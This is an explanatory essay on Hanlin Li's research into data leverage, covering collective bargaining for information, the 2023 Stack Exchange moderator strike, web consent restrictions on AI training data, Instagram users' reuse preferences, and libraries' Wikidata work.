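### Collective bargaining for information

Platforms already bargain over data. By early 2024 Reddit had data licenses worth $203 million, and the volunteers who wrote the posts got none of it. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), Vincent (the lead author), Matthew Prewitt of the nonprofit RadicalxChange, and Li want the people who produce the data to take part in the bargaining.

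They start from an old problem in economics. In a competitive market, prices fall toward the cost of making one more unit, and one more copy of a piece of information costs almost nothing. A reporter may work on an investigation for a month, but once it is published, any reader can pass it on for free. Societies have dealt with this through copyright, secrecy, public funding and monopolies. It also helped that extracting insights from many documents was slow. AI makes it fast, and a model can use the facts in a story, which copyright does not protect, without repeating the reporter's words.

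Individual data producers have little power to resist companies. Most people exchange their data for a service in transactions too small to be worth negotiating, and the company makes billions of these deals and can do without almost any of them. Vincent and colleagues therefore propose that journalists, scientists, artists and online communities pool their data and appoint trusted organizations to negotiate payment, how a company may use the data, and what it has to report back. Meanwhile, producers would try to stop companies from getting the same data without a deal.

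This could be illegal in the United States, where antitrust law generally forbids independent sellers to agree on prices. Freelance writers who jointly refuse to license their work below a certain fee may be doing that. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice and their counterparts abroad for a "safe harbor", a rule that certain kinds of joint bargaining do not break the law. In *How collective bargaining for information, public AI, and HCI research all fit together*, a November 2025 issue of his newsletter, Vincent calls clear antitrust rules an immediate need.

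But a safe harbor from antitrust law could let a cartel of large publishers charge prices that Google can afford and a startup can't, which would strengthen the companies the proposal is supposed to restrain. The paper concedes in a footnote that collective action by labor could create a "labor cartel", which would be unhealthy for markets. It also suggests a partial remedy, a license open to everyone except the market leaders. A good safe harbor would need rules on who may join, what they may bargain over and whether small developers get easier terms, and the paper leaves most of this to regulators.

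Vincent and colleagues consider two alternatives, regulation and open AI models. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have political influence and governments find it hard to coordinate. Open models, which anyone can download, would spread the technology more widely, but the people with the most capital would still profit most from them. They also warn of a "capital singularity", in which wealth and information end up with very few owners or even one. This warning is much more speculative than their account of why single producers bargain badly, and they offer no measurements to support it.

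AI companies might have reasons of their own to agree. Vincent and colleagues think the companies would get better data from people with a stake in the result. Vincent adds in a blog post that companies selling AI output face the same problem as writers, because others can copy the text and media they sell. These companies may therefore want some of the same legal protections.

### Do AI companies still need new data?

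This bargaining power depends on companies needing data they don't already have. The 2021 paper dealt largely with systems such as recommenders, which benefit from a steady supply of new clicks and ratings. A chatbot, by contrast, can keep using an explanation of a boiler repair for years. Li and colleagues call the time that data stays useful its "shelf life" and note that a long one reduces the producers' leverage. They suggest legal limits on how long companies may use some records.

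Developers now also train models on synthetic data, which other models generate, and with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting feedback. Vincent argued in June 2026 that even these methods have "massive data dependencies" somewhere in the process of training and testing a system. That is plausible, but a strike withholds only future work, and a company can depend heavily on text it copied in 2020 while hardly needing what the same people will write next year. Vincent's argument therefore supports a tax on past use better than it supports a strike.

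In the November 2025 newsletter, Vincent suggested that it may soon make sense to assume that some models already contain most public information, and to count what they lack instead. That would include tomorrow's news, unpublished research and private records, so reporters and scientists probably have more to bargain with than people who post general advice. Vincent also expected evidence to emerge in 2026 that AI had become worse in some fields because people had stopped producing good material for it. The 2025 paper gives the same warning, that the supply of fresh data will shrink if producers lose their reasons to share. This could hurt AI companies, but it would also hurt everyone else who uses the information, and it could happen without any group organizing a strike or winning a concession.

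Vincent also sees leverage in the data that companies need to test their models. He predicts that at least one professional body, in medicine or law for example, will refuse to approve the use of a capable AI model. He also expects companies to guard against this kind of pressure by hiring evaluators on short contracts and giving them few chances to talk to each other.

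## What has she studied at UT Austin since 2023?

In June 2023, two months before Li started in Austin, volunteers at Stack Exchange stopped moderating its question-and-answer sites, and many other users stopped posting. Vincent and Hecht had studied data strikes in simulations. This real strike, which was partly over AI, became the subject of the fullest study Li's group in Texas has produced.

### Why Stack Exchange's volunteers went on strike

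*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the strike from online discussions and interviews. Yiwei Wu, one of Li's doctoral students, led the work, and Li is the last of the four authors. The researchers first collected 15 threads from Meta Stack Exchange, where volunteers and staff discuss policy for the whole network. The threads date from June 2023 to September 2024 and contain 2,070 answers and comments. The researchers then contacted 195 people and interviewed 14. Most of the 14 were long-standing users and moderators, and three were former employees.

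The network has 173 sites, the largest of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. Users earn reputation points for good questions and answers, and the points unlock moderation privileges such as editing or closing posts. Users also elect moderators to handle difficult cases. People who had helped run the sites for years saw themselves as the company's partners, and many thought it had stopped treating them that way.

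They often pointed to 2019, when the company removed a well-known volunteer called Monica as a moderator, without warning and for unclear reasons. Several other moderators resigned in protest. The company also proposed letting people vote on posts without first earning reputation, although contributors saw that requirement as a basic check on quality. One former community manager, whose job was to explain the company and the volunteers to each other, no longer knew which business plans were secret and "just stopped talking".

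After the release of ChatGPT, newcomers began posting AI-generated answers to collect reputation points quickly. Eighteen communities on the network had banned such content by April 2023, according to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026). On May 29 the company privately asked moderators to stop enforcing these bans, and the policy it published the next day differed from the private version. The company complained that moderators relied on AI detectors and drove newcomers away. Moderators replied that they mainly used their own rules of thumb. Both sides may have been partly right, since the paper describes the communities as combining detectors with moderators' judgment.

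The volunteers' other new grievance was about the data dump, a public copy of everything on the network. The company paused it and planned to charge for its API, the interface programs use to fetch data. In the study's text, the pause came in March 2023, but in its timeline the chief executive pushed to close the dump on June 7, after the strike had begun. Volunteers had used the dumps to make offline copies for people without internet access, such as prisoners. One former moderator said that many contributors could accept the company selling data commercially, but not the loss of free access for researchers and other future users.

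Contributors also wanted credit. The license on their posts requires anyone who reuses them to name the source, and they complained that AI companies trained on their answers without doing so. Few of their demands were about pay, unlike those of the freelancers and artists for whom Li and Vincent have proposed collective bargaining.

### What the strike won

Moderators started planning on June 1 in a private channel on Discord, a chat service. On June 5 they launched a public petition and called on ordinary users to stop asking, answering and voting. News spread from this small group through a public Discord space, a website and posts on Meta Stack Exchange. Some users learned about Monica only when they read why the moderators were striking. The moderators also elected representatives to negotiate with the company.

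The strikers had more leverage through moderation than through data. One moderator told Wu and colleagues that a small site could cope with five days without moderators, but that on Stack Overflow "all the queues would fill up immediately". Withholding answers hurts a company more slowly, because visitors can still read the millions already posted. The strike therefore provides little evidence of what users without moderation powers could achieve by withholding data alone.

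According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), the company agreed after the negotiations to let moderators remove AI-generated posts. Wu and colleagues add that the company formally agreed to consider the community's feedback before future changes, which they treat as a binding commitment. A former community manager described the outcome more modestly, saying that one of the main achievements was "getting an avenue to open discussions", which a company can hold and still do what it had planned. Several contributors continued to distrust the company.

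Some of them left. Codidact, a nonprofit alternative that volunteers had started after the Monica affair, gained people who had used both sites and now quit Stack Exchange. But the volunteers who built it had jobs and lived in different time zones, its interface looked dated, and it had too few people to answer questions. As one former moderator put it, "communities don't migrate. Communities fragment." Others stayed and shared copies of the data dump over BitTorrent, which spreads files across many people's computers, so that the company could not make the archive disappear.

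### Exit, voice and loyalty

Wu and colleagues explain this sequence with a framework from the economist Albert O. Hirschman. Someone who is unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or try to change it by speaking up (voice). Loyalty, here meaning commitment to the platform, makes people more willing to stay and try to change it. In the researchers' account, the company lost its volunteers' loyalty over several years by ignoring what they told it. The volunteers had no comparable site to move to, so they went on strike, which Hirschman placed "on the border between voice and exit".

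Wu and colleagues recommend that platforms adopt binding ways for users to influence decisions, because a company can ignore the results of a survey. For example, a community representative on the board could have a veto over network-wide moderation policy. They also propose a review board of users, moderators and staff to oversee what data the company shares with AI developers, much as university ethics boards oversee research.

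Few companies will give up that much power unless their volunteers might otherwise leave, so the researchers also recommend making the threat of leaving credible. Platforms can let people take their data with them, which the social network Bluesky has made a design goal. Communities can keep backups and meet regularly somewhere the platform does not control. Wu and colleagues argue that companies benefit too, because the risk of losing users discourages them from making decisions that lead to expensive conflicts.

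Credible exit is hard to reconcile with collective bargaining for information, which Li proposed with Vincent and Prewitt in the same year. A public copy of the archive lets a community start again elsewhere, but it also lets any AI company take the archive without negotiating. Wu and colleagues suggest keeping the public copy free and charging large customers for faster access, as Wikimedia does, but a company that needs the text only once could still use the free copy.

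The claim in the study's title, that AI was not the root cause, depends heavily on what participants remember. One former moderator thought there would have been no strike if the same problem had come up in 2015, before the company had lost people's trust. This is plausible, but interviews held more than a year after the strike cannot confirm it. A better test would be to compare Stack Exchange with a platform that had the same flood of AI posts but no history of quarrels. Nearly all the interviewees had been active for at least five years, so the study heard little from newcomers, whom the AI bans affected most. The only interviewees from the company were three former employees.

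The researchers did not measure how many people took part or what the strike cost the company. Separating the strike's effects from ChatGPT's would be difficult anyway. *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, a summary of the study on the Community Data Science Collective's blog, cites a newsletter reporting that Stack Overflow now gets about as much new content as it did at its launch in 2008. Generative AI accounts for most of the decline in new content.

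### Whose consent?

Stack Exchange was one of many sites that restricted access to their data in these years. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) measured the extent of these restrictions. Shayne Longpre led the project, and Li was one of 49 authors.

The team audited 14,000 web domains that supply text to collections used for AI training, such as C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and tracked how the sites' rules had changed over time. A site can state its rules in its terms of service, a legal text for people to read, and in a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should avoid. The abstract of *Consent in Crisis* reports that the two often conflicted. For example, a site might forbid scraping in its terms but allow every crawler in its robots.txt.

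Longpre and colleagues found that by 2024, terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a summary by the European think tank Open Future, reports that more than 28 percent of C4's most actively maintained and critical sources had blocked crawling completely through robots.txt, up from almost none a year earlier. The sites developers most want to keep collecting from were therefore closing quickly. Because the first figure covers all of C4 and the second only these sources, the gap between them does not show how often a site's terms of service and robots.txt disagree.

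The researchers warn that if developers obey these restrictions, their training data will become less varied and less current, and academic and noncommercial projects will suffer along with the large companies. But Wu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that crawlers increasingly ignore robots.txt, and one of their interviewees said the file stops only "the ethical crawlers". A count of restrictions therefore measures what sites have asked for, and developers may still be collecting much of the same text.

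It is also unclear whose consent the rules represent, because the site's owner sets them and may not have consulted the people who wrote the posts. Reddit, Twitter and Tumblr had a commercial reason to restrict access, since they could then sell the content. Stack Exchange contributors were angry because the company had restricted access to text that they wanted to share.

Wu also led a review, with Ajmani, Longpre and Li, of what researchers do with data once it is in a dataset. Li's CV lists the review, *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, as a 2024 paper in the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), NeurIPS opened this track in 2021 and began requiring a valid license for each dataset a year later.

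Documentation is now common there. Of the 497 papers in the 2025 track, 426 came with a retrievable description in Croissant, a standard format that software can read, according to *Croissant Baker* (2026). Most of the exceptions were among the 72 papers that gave no public address for their data, only 3 of which had such a description. But *Datasheets Aren't Enough* argues that the conference's policies still mostly ask researchers to describe their data, which doesn't guarantee its quality. A complete description also doesn't mean that the people who produced the data agreed to its use.

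### What Instagram users would accept

Artists and other professionals have complained about AI training, but most people who post online do not make a living from their posts. In *Understanding Social Media Users’ Perspectives for Content Reuse*, Sinha and Li (2026) surveyed 478 Instagram users from a university network about what reuse of their content they would accept and at what price.

To find out what people would charge for commercial reuse of their content, the researchers used a reverse auction, in which people bid to sell and the lowest bid wins. A very high bid will probably lose, so respondents had a reason not to exaggerate. The median price was $62, but some people asked for thousands of dollars.

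A fair number of respondents accepted reuse in search results, education and academic research. Most considered generative AI negotiable, depending on the terms, whether the model was nonprofit or commercial, so their reservations were not only about other people making a profit. Still, payment made almost every use more acceptable.

These prices also show why people who sell their data individually are in a weak bargaining position. A company that needed only half of these users' photos could buy from everyone who asked for $62 or less and ignore the rest.

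The results may not apply to Instagram users in general, since people connected to one university are likely to be younger and better educated. The answers also predate the paper. Sinha and Li presented early findings in 2024 from 478 respondents, whom they then called "content creators", and opinions about AI may have shifted since.

### Librarians who give data away

Librarians and archivists often want as many people as possible to reuse their data. In *Data Work in Memory Institutions*, Sinha, Acker and Li (2025) interviewed 15 professionals at 12 libraries, archives and museums about their use of Wikidata. Eight only uploaded records. Three worked at institutions that mainly downloaded information, such as authors' birth dates for a catalog. The other four did both. Sinha and colleagues recommend this to everyone because institutions and Wikidata can then correct and complete each other's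 records.

Most contributors wanted to make their collections easier to find. Without Wikidata, a cataloger's research into who appears in an old photograph may stay in a library's internal system, where hardly anyone sees it. Wikidata also lists the identification numbers that libraries around the world give the same person, so a catalog can distinguish two authors with the same name. Volunteers add details that the library lacks. Some reasons were more practical. One university librarian moved thesis records to Wikidata because the system that held them was about to shut down.

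One participant liked that Wikidata "is not owned by private companies", though private companies use it in search engines and AI models, among other things. Unlike Reddit's moderators, these contributors are paid for the work, and one spent 90 percent of his working time on it. Their salaries come from libraries or museums, often public ones, and the companies that benefit pay no part of them.

All the participants found Wikidata hard to learn. Some also disagreed with volunteers about standards. A Wikidata administrator had assigned genders to people at one cataloger's university based on their first names or pronouns. The cataloger repeatedly removed the genders, and the administrator did not respond to her requests to stop. A museum employee thought rules designed for universal access were a poor fit for Indigenous knowledge, which can lose its local and spiritual context when reduced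 to database fields.

Institutions rarely worked together, and the only joint effort that Sinha and colleagues found was a pilot project for catalogers. Most participants could not tell whether their records had brought anyone to their collections, which made it harder to ask their employers for more time and staff. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, and the researchers recruited participants partly through networks of professionals already interested in linked data. Institutions that gave up on Wikidata or never tried it might describe the obstacles differently.

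### Grants and current projects

In July 2025 Li won $49,450 from the Wikimedia Research Fund to help libraries, archives and museums see what difference their Wikidata contributions make. She, Sinha and Vincent plan to build a free tool that shows this and helps the institutions decide where to spend their time, according to UT Austin School of Information's *Prof. Hanlin Li Wins Wikimedia Grant to Help Memory Institutions Share Data* (2025). Li hopes the tool will fill gaps in online information about lesser-known authors, buildings and places. The idea dates back to a May 2024 workshop where librarians learned to use Wikidata.

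The tool will have to estimate effects that are hard to trace. A visit from a search engine may show up in a library's web traffic, but a chatbot can use a fact from Wikidata without linking to the library. If the tool counts only visits, it will miss much of the value that AI companies get from the work.

Li received another $10,000 that summer from a university program for international research to organize a workshop on algorithmic collective action. The workshop took place at NeurIPS in San Diego on December 6, 2025. NeurIPS's *Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) lists six organizers, including Li, Vincent and Elliot Creager of the University of Waterloo.

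The organizers used the term broadly. Their examples in the Algorithmic Collective Action workshop's *About the workshop* include DoorDash couriers who declined orders together to raise their pay, artists who filled DeviantArt with "No AI Art" posts, and users who moved from X to Bluesky. Only some of these campaigns try to change what an algorithm learns; the others pressure the company that runs it, much as the Stack Exchange strikers did.

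Several talks were technical, including one on conscious data contribution (Algorithmic Collective Action workshop, *Oral presentations*), but the workshop's organizers also invited people with experience of organizing workers. Lilly Irani, who has supported Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and taxi drivers for more than a decade, urged researchers who want to help such groups to build relationships with them and be accountable to them (Irani, 2025, *Invited talk by Lilly Irani*). Her advice matters for a field that often tests its ideas in simulations, where organizers don't have to persuade anyone to join.

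Sinha's CV lists two further projects under Li's supervision. In the first, which began in June 2025, Sinha is studying how speakers of different languages create and maintain their own voice datasets on Mozilla Common Voice, the platform where Li's undergraduates record speech as an assignment. Because the platform exists to share recordings, even a community whose language is rare in AI training data has little opportunity to set terms for their use.

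Since January 2026 Sinha has also been working with Li and Allen Lin on what people think about AI training on their private data, and on designs that would give them meaningful control over it. Li's earlier research was mostly about public websites, but she had widened her argument by March 2025, when she gave engineers a talk called "All labor is now data labor".
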